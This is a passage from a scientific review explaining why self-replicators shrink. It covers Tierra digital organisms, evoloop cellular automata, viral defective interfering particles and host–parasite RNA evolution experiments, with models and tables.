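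In Ray's example, one flipped bit in instruction 42 changes the label at the start of the copying routine from 1100 to 1110, the pattern that marks the end of the program. The program then finds its "end" about halfway along, measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that much. The missing part includes the copying routine, so the daughter is a parasite, which can reproduce only by running a neighbour's routine.

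Each do-nothing instruction is five bits long. Flipping any of four bits turns it into another kind of instruction and breaks the label, while flipping the fifth swaps 0 for 1 and makes a different label. Labels and search patterns make up 60% of the ancestor, so most mutations hit the instructions the program uses to locate sections of its own code, though only some of these mutations affect its length.

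A single mutation can therefore remove many instructions at once. The manual describes a 69-instruction program that appeared while the dominant self-copiers had 79 instructions. According to the system's records, its parent had 85. Smaller changes can come from Tierra's deliberately unreliable arithmetic, in which an instruction that should add one occasionally adds two or nothing. Virtual Life reports that the rate of these flaws has a "profound effect" on how fast programs shrink, plausibly because an error in a program's measurement of its own length directly changes the length of its daughter. In one run, the method of measurement also evolved. The programs lost their end label, measured the distance from their beginning to a label in the middle, and doubled it.

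The manual also explains two rules for reproduction. Daughters must have a minimum size (12 instructions in the sample settings), because otherwise some mutants spawn large numbers of very small cells. A mother must also copy a minimum number of instructions before dividing (70% of its own length in the sample settings), because otherwise mutants produce large numbers of empty cells. The smallest working self-copier that evolved had 22 instructions, so a minimum size of 12 would not explain why the shrinking stopped.

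### The slicer power

The length of a program's turn can depend on the length of the program. Ray made the number of cycles in a turn proportional to the program's length L raised to a power p, which he called the slicer power:

cycles per turn = c·L^p.

If a program needs C cycles to make a copy, it needs C/(c·L^p) turns, so its growth rate is proportional to

L^p / C.

With p = 0, every program gets the same number of cycles per turn. The number of cycles needed to copy a program rises almost in proportion to its length, so a program half as long as another, but otherwise like it, reproduces nearly twice as fast. With p = 1, called size-neutral allocation, processor time is proportional to length, which cancels this advantage. The growth rate then depends on C/L, the number of cycles per instruction copied. With p above 1, a longer program gains more processor time than it needs to copy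 the extra instructions, so selection favours length itself.

An enzyme copying RNA roughly resembles the case of p = 0, in which every program gets equal turns whatever its length. The enzyme works no faster on a strand of 4,000 nucleotides than on one of 500, so the longer strand takes longer to copy. In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, the mathematician Russell Standish reports that Ray's earliest Tierra experiments also divided processor time evenly. The sample settings in Tierra's manual still give every program turns that average 25 cycles.

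Ray tried all three kinds of allocation. When selection favoured small size, programs shrank and small parasites multiplied. When it favoured large size, program lengths usually rose in steps to a plateau in the upper hundreds of instructions, but in one run they kept rising past 23,000. A program of that length and its unfinished daughter would fill more than three-quarters of the usual 60,000-instruction memory.

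The size-neutral runs, which had lasted up to 2.86 billion cycles by the time of Ray's 1991 paper, behaved less predictably. Programs stayed near 80 instructions for 178 million to 1.44 billion cycles. Then, within one or two million cycles, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over.

Two communities later died out, shortly after the dominant program length rose from the 400s to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate as the programs grew. At his usual copying error rates, an 80-instruction program averages 0.03 to 0.08 errors per copy, and a program of 700 to 1,400 instructions averages 0.3 to 1.4. He suggests, without having tested it, that the genomes "may simply have 'melted'", which sounds like the error threshold.

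The code that programs gained as they grew seems to have done little. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish followed a size-neutral run in which programs grew from 80 instructions to 526 by 1.4 billion cycles. He counted the positions in each program where some mutation would change how it interacted with other programs. The 80-instruction ancestor had 62 such positions, while a 397-instruction program that appeared at 3.3 billion cycles had 28.

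The same problem occurs in MacTierra, a Macintosh version of the simulator. Its *Document overview* explains that size-neutral selection produces large programs that receive plenty of processor time but use only a small part of their code. The optional "Select for lean creatures" setting therefore adjusts a program's processor time according to the share of its genome it uses to reproduce.

### Runs that stopped at different lengths

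Ray used the shrinking to measure how well evolution was optimising the code. In runs of 500 million cycles he compared eight mutation rates, from one mutation per program per generation down to one per 128 programs. At the two highest rates the genomes tended to disintegrate, and the community often died. Programs shrank fastest, and without this risk, when one in four mutated each generation. At lower rates the code was optimised progressively more slowly.

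He then repeated the run at the best rate, changing only the seed of the random number generator. In each run, the programs shrank to a limit and stayed there even when he let the run continue much longer. The limit was 22 instructions in one run, and 27 and 30 in others.

The 22-instruction program copied itself in 146 cycles, compared with 839 for the ancestor. Its length fell by a factor of 3.6 and its copying time by a factor of 5.75, so shortening was only part of the improvement. With the ancestor's method, copying 22 instructions would have taken about 259 cycles, with 220 for the copying loop and 39 for everything else. The descendant's loop used 6 cycles per instruction instead of 10, or 132 in total, and everything else took only 14. By this calculation, the shorter length made copying 3.2 times faster and the better method made it another 1.8 times faster.

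Ray took the runs that stuck at 27 and 30 instructions as examples of a local optimum, a design that small changes can only make worse although a better one exists. This is plausible because the program's labels, self-measurement and copying loop all have to fit together. Removing one more instruction may require several other changes at once, each of which would break the program on its own.

A difference of a few instructions did not always decide which program won. With mutation switched off and selection favouring small size, Ray put a 79-instruction program into the memory with programs of other lengths. Neither side won when the other program had 80 or 81 instructions, and the two populations settled into a small cycle. The shorter program had a clear advantage only against 90 instructions, and a 93-instruction rival died out after about 6 million cycles. One 89-instruction program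 disappeared in less than a million cycles, but it executed about 40% more instructions per copy than normal.

The copying-time model predicts that even a 1% advantage should compound until one type wins, so it does not predict the stalemates. Without mutation the system is nearly deterministic, and the fixed order of the queues may have kept the two types in balance. In any case, an inefficient copying method was a worse handicap than ten extra instructions.

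### Unrolled loops

Ray later gave Tierra other machine languages. Ray (1995), in *Complex Structures*, reports eight runs with one of them, instruction set four, under selection for small size. The ancestor had 82 instructions and took 688 cycles to copy itself. Some runs reached 23 instructions, in as few as 400 generations, and others stopped at 24, 26, 35 or 43. The longer programs look like local optima again, but Ray noticed that most of them used fewer cycles per instruction copied.

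The table gives his figures for the smallest program from each run. The last column is length times cycles per instruction, which is the number of cycles needed to copy the whole program.

| Length | Instructions copied per pass of the loop | Cycles per instruction copied | Cycles per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 3 | 3.33 | 143 |
| 35 | 3 | 3.49 | 122 |
| 26 | 2 | 3.73 | 97 |
| 24 | 2 | 3.96 | 95 |
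| 23 | 1 | 4.96 | 114 |
| 23 | 1 | 5.04 | 116 |
| 23 | 1 | 5.09 | 117 |
| 26 | 1 | 5.19 | 135 |
| 82 (ancestor) | 1 | 8.39 | 688 |

The more efficient programs had evolved a technique that programmers call unrolling the loop. In instruction set four, each pass of the ancestor's copying loop copies an instruction, reduces a counter by one, checks whether the counter has reached zero, and jumps back to the top. Only the copying and counting are needed for every instruction. By repeating those two steps within the loop, a program can copy two or three instructions for each check and jump.

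If each step takes one cycle, a loop that copies u instructions per pass uses

(2u + 2)/u = 2 + 2/u

cycles per instruction, which is 4 for an ordinary loop, 3 for a doubled one and 2.67 for a tripled one. All eight evolved programs fit this formula with an additional 19 to 31 cycles per copy, a plausible cost for measuring, requesting memory and dividing. The ancestor does not fit. Its loop must have cost more, perhaps because the processor also had to step through the labels inside it.

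Unrolling the loop adds code that must also be copied. Doubling the loop of a 23-instruction program saves about 23 cycles. If this takes two extra instructions, copying them takes about 6 cycles, so the net saving is around 17. Tripling the loop saves only another 8 cycles or so and adds more than 5 cycles of copying. With equal processor shares, tripling therefore adds almost nothing to the gain from doubling.

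The fastest of the eight programs was not one of the shortest. It had 24 instructions and made a copy in 95 cycles, while the three programs with 23 instructions took 114 to 117. Ray (1996), in *efficient code*, concludes more generally that optimisation "does not necessarily lead to the most compact code".

Ray suggested that some runs might have ended with longer programs because those programs were efficient, rather than because the runs had become stuck. If every program had equal turns, this explanation fails for the longest ones, because selection would favor programs that needed fewer cycles to make a whole copy. The 43-instruction program needed the most cycles of the eight, 50% more than the 24-instruction one. Running the system longer produced no significant further evolution. The runs that ended at 35 and 43 instructions seem to have reached local optima, even though their loops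 were the most efficient.

Unrolling also evolved in the original machine language. At the end of a run of 15 billion cycles, Ray found a program whose loop copied three instructions in 18 cycles, while the ancestor needed 30. The program had also evolved a way to double its share of processor time. Its loop spent three of the 18 cycles compensating for this, so the larger share outweighed the lost cycles.

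### Where the balance tips

The slicer power determines whether the 24-instruction program or the 43-instruction one multiplies faster. With equal turns of 25 cycles, the short program needs 3.8 turns per copy and the long one 5.7, so the short one multiplies about 1.5 times as fast. With size-neutral turns, a program gets one cycle for each of its instructions. The short program then needs 3.96 turns per copy and the long one 3.33, so the long one multiplies 19% faster.

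The two are equally fast when

24^p / 95 = 43^p / 143,

which gives

p = ln(143/95) / ln(43/24) ≈ 0.70.

On these figures, the 24-instruction program beats the 43-instruction program below a slicer power of about 0.70 and loses to it above that. If the 26-instruction program with the doubled loop is included, it overtakes the 24-instruction program at a power of about 0.26 and leads until about 0.77, where the 43-instruction program passes it. These calculations use only copying times and leave out mutations, parasites and the reaper.

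The figure of 0.70 applies to longer code that makes copying more efficient. Useless code helps only at a much higher power. One useless instruction makes the original 80-instruction ancestor 1.25% longer and adds 10 cycles (1.23%) to its 813. Its processor time rises by about p times 1.25%, so the extra instruction speeds up reproduction only if p is above roughly 0.98.

This agrees fairly well with Standish's results. In his earlier experiments, genomes became shorter at slicer powers below 0.9. He then ran Tierra at slicer powers from 0.90 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, for up to 10 billion cycles each. At 1.00, programs filled up with junk until one occupied more than half the memory, which left no room for a daughter and ended the run. The most complex programs, by his measure of how much of the code mattered, appeared at about 0.95 to 0.96. He calls the work a small pilot study and did not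 test whether the differences were statistically significant.

In *Complexity of Networks (reprise)*, Standish (2009) changed the simulator to refuse any request for more than about a tenth of the memory, so that size-neutral runs would last longer. Ray had seen lengths settle between 400 and 800 in most of his size-neutral runs. The difference between Standish's runs and Ray's may come from the size of the memory or the version of the software.

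At a slicer power of exactly 1, longer programs still have a slight advantage because they spread the ancestor's small overhead over more instructions. One useless instruction increases replication speed by about 0.02%. As a rule of thumb, selection acts reliably only on differences above 1/N, or about 0.27% in a population of 375 programs, so chance would mostly decide whether such an instruction stayed. This could help explain why Ray's size-neutral programs remained near 80 instructions for so long, but not why they then grew so abruptly.

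The shrinking in Tierra therefore depended on the rule for allocating processor time. Programs became smaller when a longer program did not receive enough extra time to copy its extra code. With a different exponent in the rule, the same ancestor gave rise to programs hundreds of times as long. Ray notes that under every setting, selection favors copying methods that need less processor time. The experimenter can change whether such a method makes the program shorter or longer without editing the program.

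## Self-reproducing loops on a grid

The programs in Tierra shrank when Ray's rule for sharing processor time favoured short ones. Hiroki Sayama's evoloops also shrank, although their simulated world had no such rule and no random mutations. An evoloop is a self-reproducing pattern in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each hold one of a few states. All the cells update at once, and a fixed table determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. Evoloop cells have nine possible states, and each update depends on five cells (the cell itself and the four that touch its sides), so the table has 9^5 = 59,049 entries. Because nothing is random, the same starting pattern always leads to the same history.

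### How a loop builds another loop

An evoloop looks like a square picture frame with an arm sticking out. Two walls, one inside the other, enclose a channel one cell wide, and the signals circulating in this channel are the loop's genome. Salzberg (2003), in *Emergent Evolutionary Dynamics of Self-Reproducing Cellular Automata*, describes the two kinds of gene. A state 7 gene extends the arm straight ahead by one cell when it reaches the tip, and a pair of state 4 genes turns the tip left.

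The genome keeps circulating while copies of it travel down the arm. Salzberg, Antony and Sayama (2004) report in *Complex Genetic Evolution of Self-Replicating Loops* that a loop uses its genome five times to build a daughter. The first pass extends a connecting piece, and each of the other four builds one side of the new square. The tip then bonds with an earlier part of the arm, closing the new loop with a set of genes inside. The connecting piece retracts, and both loops begin their next copy.

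Christopher Langton had published the first loop of this kind in 1984. His loops could not disappear, so dead ones filled the middle of every colony. In 1998 Sayama added a ninth state that clears away broken structures. It appears where cells form a combination that normal copying does not produce, typically because a loop has run out of room, then spreads through the connected cells and erases them. Smaller loops generally displaced larger ones in this version too, but the loops could not evolve because those altered by collisions could not reproduce. Sayama revised the rule table for the evoloop so that loops would keep working in a wider range of situations.

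### Mutations from collisions

Evoloops mutate when they collide. If a growing arm hits another loop, a growth gene moving toward the tip can be lost, leaving one side of the daughter too short. *Variation of evoloops by direct interaction of phenotypes* (Sayama, 1998) shows this happening to a loop with nine growth genes. Its daughter is rectangular and slightly smaller, and produces a loop with seven growth genes that can itself reproduce. The change here starts in the body and then reaches the genome, whereas a mutation in RNA or in a Tierra program starts in the genome.

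Collisions can also make loops larger. Salzberg traced one line of descent from a loop with six growth genes, through three intermediate forms, to a loop with seven. The most common change he saw was the insertion of blank cells into the genome as a new loop closed. Since collisions produced both larger and smaller variants, the shrinking needs another explanation.

### From species 13 to species 4

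Sayama numbered his species by how many growth genes they have, so a species 13 loop has 13. In a loop that copies itself exactly, this number is also the width of the inner wall in cells, so it measures the size of both the body and the genome.

In *Spontaneous evolution of the evoloops in finite space* (1998), Sayama started with a species 13 ancestor on a 200 by 200 grid whose opposite edges were joined. Smaller loops appeared and displaced larger ones until species 4 filled the grid. The loop's channel shrank from 56 cells in species 13 to 20 in species 4, so the genome lost 64% of its length.

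Oros and Nehaniv (2007), in *Sexyloop*, repeated the experiment with a species 13 ancestor on ten grids, from 100 to 1,000 cells across. After 50,000 updates, species 4 led on all of them, although species 5 led on the largest grid until about update 40,000. A one-cell difference in grid width can change the course of evolution. In one of Salzberg's runs, on a grid 500 cells across, a size-5 loop led for about 100,000 updates, but on grids of 499 and 501 cells the same ancestor's descendants went straight to size 4. Changing the grid width here has much the same effect as changing the random seed in Tierra.

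### Why smaller loops win

The channel of a loop of size n has 4(n + 1) cells. Each growth gene takes up three of them and the two turning genes take up six, which leaves

4(n + 1) − 3n − 6 = n − 2

blank cells. A signal can move at most one cell per update, because cells respond only to their neighbours. Five circuits of the channel therefore take at least 20(n + 1) updates. The actual copying time is longer, since the arm also has to grow, and that takes longer for a larger loop too.

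| Size | Cells in the channel | Width with outer wall | Minimum updates for five circuits | Possible genomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 100 | 15 |
| 5 | 24 | 9 | 120 | 56 |
| 8 | 36 | 12 | 180 | 3,003 |
| 13 | 56 | 17 | 280 | 2,496,144 |
| 18 | 76 | 22 | 380 | about 2.2 billion |

By this estimate, a species 4 loop copies itself about 2.8 times as fast as a species 13 loop. Oros and Nehaniv timed two species 4 loops and four species 5 loops. The species 4 loops were always faster, but they do not report the times.

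Smaller loops also need less room. A species 13 loop covers about four and a half times as much of the grid as a species 4 loop, and its arm reaches further, because every growth gene lengthens the connecting piece as well as the sides. On a crowded grid, room opens up only where a loop has dissolved. A small loop fits into more of these gaps, and its arm is exposed to collisions more briefly.

This second advantage may matter more than the copying-time model suggests. Salzberg and colleagues point out that a colony on an open grid grows roughly with the square of time, not exponentially, because it spreads over a flat surface. Large loops take longer to copy but place their daughters further away, so their colonies may advance about as fast as those of small loops. If so, small loops gain most of their advantage once the grid is full and loops compete for gaps.

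Like the ancestor program in Tierra, a species 13 loop does almost nothing except reproduce, and all its genes help build the next loop. Its 13 growth genes build a body just large enough to hold a copy of them. The loop can lose nine of these genes if its body shrinks too. Selection for replication speed can therefore shorten a genome even when every gene takes part in copying, as long as a smaller version of the whole replicator can still copy itself.

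### Why the descent stops at 4

The way the arm grows and turns probably stops size-3 loops from reproducing, rather than a lack of space for genes. Salzberg and colleagues state that loops of size 3 or less cannot reproduce because the necessary genes do not fit, but by the count above, a size-3 loop has 16 cells in its channel and needs only 15 of them. Oros and Nehaniv's evoloop runs produced some loops with two or three growth genes, but species 4 was the smallest that could reproduce.

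Evolution continued after loops reached the smallest size. Loops of the same size can have blank cells in different places among their genes, though earlier work had treated them as more or less the same. Salzberg and colleagues calculated that this allows 15 genomes at size 4, and the number rises steeply with size. They had each pair of the 15 types compete on a grid 1,000 cells across for 100,000 updates. Some types did much better than others, although all have essentially the same copying time.

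The more successful types also tended to form denser colonies, but this evidence is weaker because the correlation depended on how long the colonies had grown before their density was measured. It was 0.67 for the first 2,000 updates but between 0.27 and 0.42 for three other periods, and with 15 types, correlations that low could well be due to chance. In a separate run that began with a size-8 loop, however, the size-4 types that successively took over had higher survival and denser colonies than the types they replaced.

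### Loops that cannot shrink

Some evoloops never produce smaller descendants that can reproduce. Salzberg found one stretch of the genome that mutation seems unable to break up. It starts with a growth gene, contains the two turning genes and ends with another growth gene, and blank cells can lie before and between the turning genes. In runs of up to millions of updates, every descendant that copied itself exactly had kept this stretch intact, including its blanks. He has not proved from the rule table that this must always happen.

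A loop of size n has room for only n − 2 blanks, so a stretch with k blanks cannot fit into a loop smaller than k + 2. By choosing the ancestor, an experimenter can therefore set the minimum size to which its descendants can shrink.

When the minimum loop size was high, size mattered much less. Salzberg started one run with a size-14 loop whose descendants could shrink only to 13. Loops of sizes 14 to 17 were each common before the size-13 loop took over after about 2.7 million updates. Another run began with a loop of the minimum size, 18. A size-19 relative dominated from about 2.5 million to 8 million updates, and then the size-18 loop returned. Salzberg and colleagues ran a third population with a minimum of 15 for more than six million updates. The dominant type kept changing, generally towards larger loops, until the population died out by accident.

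The copying-time estimate helps to explain these results. A loop of size n − 1 copies itself faster than a loop of size n by about 1/n, so shrinking from size 5 to 4 increases copying speed by about 20%, but shrinking from 19 to 18 increases it by only about 5%. Salzberg argues that when the advantage is this small, larger loops can survive because smaller, faster ones frequently mutate into them. He compares this to Eigen's theory of RNA, in which selection acts on a cluster of related mutants more than on any single sequence.

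### Changing the rules of collision

Oros and Nehaniv gave evoloops a simple form of sex. In the original evoloop, an arm that hits another loop usually triggers the dissolving state. In their sexyloop, an arm that hits the side of another loop bonds with it and transfers genes into it, overwriting some or all of its genes. The change required a tenth cell state. In the first version (M1), the transfer begins only when the start of the other loop's genome reaches the junction. In the second (M2), it can begin partway through the genome.

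M1 still ended with species 4 in the lead, but M2 favoured the slower-copying species 5 on all ten grids. When Oros and Nehaniv doubled the runs to 100,000 updates, species 5 survived on every grid and still led on eight. Gene transfers were rare, with about one for every 70 ordinary reproductions on the grid 400 cells across. M1 also replaces some fatal collisions with gene transfers, so fewer deaths alone do not seem to explain why species 5 won.

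Oros and Nehaniv could not find the reason. One possibility is that a larger genome gives some protection against damage. A species 4 loop that loses a growth gene can no longer reproduce, but a species 5 loop can lose one and still reproduce. If M2 damages genomes more often than M1, this protection could matter more than faster copying.

Protecting loops from collisions can also preserve diversity. *Self-Protection and Diversity in Self-Replicating Cellular Automata* (Sayama, 2004) tested three ways for loops to defend themselves. Diversity lasted best with moderate protection that let both loops survive a collision. Such protection weakens the advantage of small loops if they usually win by destroying larger ones, but greater diversity does not by itself mean larger loops.

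Hostile surroundings changed which loops survived. Salzberg describes an experiment in which a longer-lasting dissolving state spread through the population in waves. The first wave killed every type except one of size 6. Colonies of this type consist of a thin advancing front with no living loops behind it, which may have helped it to escape. Without these waves, on a grid 500 cells across, the same type quickly gave way to loops of size 4, so its success depended on the hostile conditions. In *Evolutionary dynamics of cellular automata-based self-replicators in hostile environments*, Salzberg, Antony and Sayama (2004) suggest that evolution towards greater complexity may be possible in practice even with such simple replicators.

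Twenty years later, that possibility remains largely unrealised. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024) reviews the evoloop and its successors, including newer automata whose cells hold continuous values instead of a few fixed states. One or a few types eventually dominated nearly all the evolving systems it covers, and Sayama and Nehaniv know of no general way to prevent this. They consider changing environments the most promising remedy proposed so far, but warn that these may not work indefinitely.

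## Replicators that lose the means of copying themselves

Spiegelman's RNA could lose its replicase gene because the experimenter added the enzyme to every tube. Another replicator can also supply the copying machinery. A viral genome without the gene still multiplies in a cell where an intact virus is making replicase, and a Tierra program can reproduce without its own copying routine if its processor runs a neighbour's. A replicator that depends on another in this way is a parasite, and the one that supplies the machinery is its host. Parasites are the extreme case of shrinking because they have lost even the sequence that encodes the means of copying.

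### Why losing the machinery pays

A replicase copies any RNA that it recognises, whether or not that RNA encoded it. An RNA's share of the enzyme therefore depends on how readily the enzyme binds and copies it, and a mutant that no longer encodes a working enzyme loses almost nothing. *Primitive Compartmentalization for the Sustainable Replication of Genetic Molecules* (2021) describes how most mutations in an RNA that copies other RNAs would destroy this ability but leave the molecule usable as a template. The resulting parasite no longer needs the sequence for the lost ability, so it tends to shrink.

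Copying templates more selectively helps a replicase only up to a point. *Biomathematical enzyme kinetics model of prebiotic autocatalytic RNA networks* (2025) argues that a replicase specific enough to copy only its own kind would quickly lose its activity through mutation.

A small model shows what parasites do to a well-mixed population. Suppose that h hosts and p parasites share one pool of enzyme, and that each host supplies enough enzyme to make b copies between one dilution and the next. If the enzyme copies a parasite s times as readily as a host, the average numbers of new copies are

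per host: b·h / (h + s·p),

per parasite: s·b·h / (h + s·p).

The table uses b = 10 and s = 2, with a fivefold dilution after each round.

| Share of parasites | New copies per host | New copies per parasite | Hosts after dilution | Parasites after dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 10 | 20 | × 2.2 | × 4.2 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 6.7 | × 0.87 | × 1.5 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1.1 | × 0.31 | × 0.41 |

At any ratio of parasites to hosts, a parasite leaves more copies than a host, so the share of parasites keeps rising. Only hosts supply enzyme, so as their share falls, both types leave fewer copies, until neither is copied fast enough to offset the dilution. The parasites never die out first, so the hosts cannot recover. *On the Origin of DNA Genomes* (2011) also notes that parasites can drive well-mixed replicators extinct. Hosts can persist only if some of them end up with few parasites nearby,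 and in each case below, something separates them from parasites.

### A program that runs its neighbour's code

A single mutation in Tierra's ancestor can produce 0045aaa, a 45-instruction parasite that lacks a copying routine. Ray (1995), in *parasites*, explains how it uses a neighbour's routine instead. Tierra protects a program's memory only against writing, so other programs can run the code there. When the parasite calls the copying routine, its processor searches the surrounding memory for the right label, generally up to 200 to 400 instructions away. If an 80-instruction program lies within that range, the processor runs that program's routine and copies the parasite's 45 instructions. Parasites typically appear within the first few million instructions of a run.

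The parasite uses its own processor, so it takes no processor time from its host. It harms hosts by filling memory with its daughters. The copying loop takes ten cycles per instruction copied, or 450 cycles for the parasite and 800 for the host. When every program gets equal turns, this gives the parasite a speed advantage of almost 1.8 to 1.

This advantage depends on hosts being common. In his 1991 paper, Ray ran the two types together with mutation switched off. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within range. Their failed calls counted as errors, which moved them up the reaper's queue, so they died sooner. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles. The limited search range provides the separation that the well-mixed model lacks, because a host with no parasites nearby can multiply undisturbed.

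Ray also saw hosts evolve that 0045aaa could not use, and others, called "hyper-parasites", that exploited parasites. A hyper-parasite's copying routine doesn't return control to the program that called it. It jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction code, which measures the hyper-parasite again after each copy. Once a parasite's processor has run this code, it holds the hyper-parasite's location and length, and from then on it copies the hyper-parasite.

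### Viruses with missing genes

Virologists had known of such parasites for decades. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of viruses and their defective interfering particles*, Muthupandiyan and Yin (2026) recount how Preben von Magnus passed influenza virus from one culture to the next without diluting it. Non-infectious particles accumulated, and the output of infectious virus fell. These defective interfering particles carry viral genomes that usually lack one or more essential genes. They can multiply only in a cell that an intact virus has also infected, where the two compete for replicase, coat proteins and other resources. Their host is the intact virus, although the cell provides much of the machinery.

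The lack of dilution matters because it makes such double infections likely. If intact viruses land on cells at random, with an average of m per cell, a defective particle shares its cell with at least one of them with probability

1 − e^(−m).

A defective particle has a 95% chance of entering a cell that contains an intact virus when there are on average three intact viruses per cell, but only a 1% chance when there is one per hundred cells. At the lower number, most intact viruses infect a cell alone. Defective particles therefore multiply while intact virus is plentiful and decline once they have made it rare, after which the virus recovers. Experiments with influenza and with vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock, have shown such cycles.

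The virus can also evolve resistance to defective particles. In one set of experiments with vesicular stomatitis virus, researchers combined viruses with defective particles from different passages. The viruses resisted particles from the same period but remained susceptible to those from later and much earlier passages. Later work traced the resistance to mutations that changed which templates the viral replicase bound.

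Muthupandiyan and Yin built a model of this pursuit. Each virus or defective particle has a position x in a two-dimensional space of traits, which could include how strongly its genome binds the replicase. Interference is strongest between similar types and fades with distance along a bell curve. Leaving out crowding and a penalty for straying from the average virus, a virus at x grows at the rate

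r − α·|x|² − η − (interference from particles near x),

where r is the maximum growth rate and η the rate at which copying errors turn viruses into new defective particles. A virus can escape its parasites by moving away from them in trait space, but the term α·|x|² means it grows more slowly the further it strays from its best design.

Depending on the parameters, the model produces stable coexistence, an endless chase, the loss of the defective particles, or the extinction of both. Chases are most common when interference is of intermediate strength and particles decay slowly. The trait space is abstract, so the model predicts kinds of behaviour better than it predicts what any particular virus will do.

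### Parasites as a treatment

In 1967, Mills and colleagues suggested that their shortened RNA might lead to a way of interfering with viral replication, because it bound the replicase efficiently but could no longer produce virus. According to *Identification, functional analysis, and clinical applications of defective viral genomes* (2025), the idea has now been tested in animals, including with particles designed against SARS-CoV-2, influenza A and flaviviruses, the family that includes dengue.

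Work on HIV is the most advanced, but its results are mixed. *Therapeutic interfering particles against HIV* (Gruell, Odidika and Schommers, 2024) discusses a study in which Leon Weinberger and colleagues tested engineered HIV particles as an alternative to lifelong drug treatment. *Quantifying the Inhibitory Efficacy of HIV-1 Therapeutic Interfering Particles* (2025) reports that a single injection of such particles substantially reduced the amount of virus in non-human primates, but that clinical trials of defective particles in people with HIV showed no benefit. In the paper's own model, an infected cell still produces some virus even with ten engineered particles for each intact virus, which suggests that interference has to be very strong.

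Some people with HIV carry naturally occurring defective HIV genomes. *Superinfection promotes replication and diversification of defective HIV-1 proviruses* (2025) tested one whose deletions resemble those of an engineered particle. In cell culture, when intact virus infected a cell carrying the defective genome, the defective genome spread to an average of 1.86 new cells. Anything above 1 is enough to keep spreading. The intact virus spread to an average of 6.40 new cells from an ordinary cell, but only 0.84 from a cell carrying the defective genome. According to the study, this interference is unlikely to affect the intact virus outside cell culture, because the defective genome spreads so weakly.

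Nipah virus causes severe brain and lung disease in people. *Prophylactic protection from lethal henipavirus disease mediated by Nipah-derived defective interfering particles* (2025) found that defective interfering particles protected hamsters when given up to three days before exposure to the virus, but not when given afterward. The particles came from a Malaysian strain and worked best against it. They also gave strong protection against a Bangladeshi strain under some schedules, but did little against the more distantly related Hendra virus. This pattern fits the idea that a parasite depends on a close match with its host's copying machinery.

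### RNA that encodes its own replicase

Norikazu Ichihashi and his colleagues put a working replicase gene back into the test tube. Their host RNA is about 2,000 nucleotides long and encodes the main part of Qβ replicase. Purified protein-making machinery from *E. coli* translates the gene. Unlike the RNA in Spiegelman's tubes, this RNA has to supply an enzyme before anything can be copied. Parasitic RNAs of about 220 nucleotides soon appear, probably through recombination that removes the gene but leaves the ends the replicase recognises.

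Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues (2016), in *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system*, ran the reaction in ordinary tubes and in water droplets one micrometre in radius, suspended in oil. Every five hours they diluted the mixture fivefold with fresh ingredients. Parasites appeared within 5 to 10 hours in both and reached about 100 times the concentration of the hosts. In the tubes, host and parasite RNAs then declined until they were undetectable and did not recover over five more rounds. In the droplets, both began to increase again after 45 hours, then rose and fell in cycles.

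After 43 rounds, the hosts in the droplets had become more resistant to parasites. When Bansho and colleagues mixed hosts with a hundredfold excess of parasites, the parasites suppressed the original host, but an evolved host and the parasites reached almost equal amounts. Tests with purified enzymes showed that most of the resistance came from the replicase, which had four amino acid changes. The evolved enzyme copied hosts but produced no detectable parasite.

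Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, extended the experiment to 120 rounds. From round 94 onwards, new parasites of about 1,070 and 510 nucleotides appeared. To see how hosts and parasites had adapted to each other, they mixed equal amounts of one host and one parasite for three hours.

| Parasite | Host | Growth of the parasite |
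|---|---|---|
| 220 nucleotides, round 13 | Original | About 200-fold |
| 220 nucleotides, round 13 | Round 99 | Negligible |
| 1,070 nucleotides, round 99 | Round 99 | About 20-fold |
| 1,070 nucleotides, round 99 | Round 115 | Less than 2-fold |
| 510 nucleotides, round 115 | Round 115 | About 20-fold |
| 510 nucleotides, round 115 | Round 99 | Hardly any |

The longer parasites had kept part of a site in the middle of the replicase gene that helps the enzyme recognise its template. Furubayashi and colleagues suggest that the hosts first evolved a replicase that relied more on this site, which left the shortest parasites with little access to the enzyme. A parasite that kept the site took longer to copy, but the enzyme could still recognise it, so selection for replication speed had made parasites longer.

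Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) continued the experiment to round 240 in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*. Three host lineages and two parasite lineages coexisted for roughly the last 50 rounds. One host's replicase copied all five types, while the other two hosts' replicases were more selective. Two further runs, branched from the main one before round 80, also ended with several coexisting lineages but accumulated different mutations.

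Mizuuchi and colleagues then isolated one RNA from each lineage and grew the five together. Four persisted for at least 22 rounds, and one host disappeared, possibly because it needed an RNA they had not isolated. In simulations, removing any one of these four tended to eliminate at least one other. For example, without the parasite that specialises in the generous host, that host displaced a rival. The parasites had come to help keep the community diverse, although no host genome had grown much beyond its original length.

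### How compartments protect hosts

Droplets help because molecules enter them at random. Suppose that half of all molecules are parasites and that a droplet receives λ molecules on average. The number of parasites it receives then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ/2, and the droplet is free of parasites with probability

e^(−λ/2).

The fraction of droplets without parasites is 0.61 when λ is 1 and 0.007 when λ is 10. When λ is 1, 37% of droplets are empty, so only 24% contain functional molecules and no parasites. But functional molecules and parasites enter droplets independently, so 61% of the functional molecules start in a droplet without parasites. Even when parasites greatly outnumber functional molecules, many functional molecules can still be in droplets without parasites if both are dilute. At one point in the cycle that Bansho and colleagues studied, there were a hundred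 parasites per functional molecule but only one parasite per four droplets, so a functional molecule had a 78% chance of being in a droplet without parasites.

Separation is not enough if parasites can multiply on their own. In *Transient compartmentalization of RNA replicators prevents extinction due to parasites*, Matsumura, Kun and colleagues (2016) tested this by supplying purified Qβ replicase to every droplet. Their functional RNA contained a ribozyme, an RNA that works like an enzyme, which cut another molecule and made the droplet glow orange. The short RNAs that arose had lost this function but could still multiply in a droplet by themselves.

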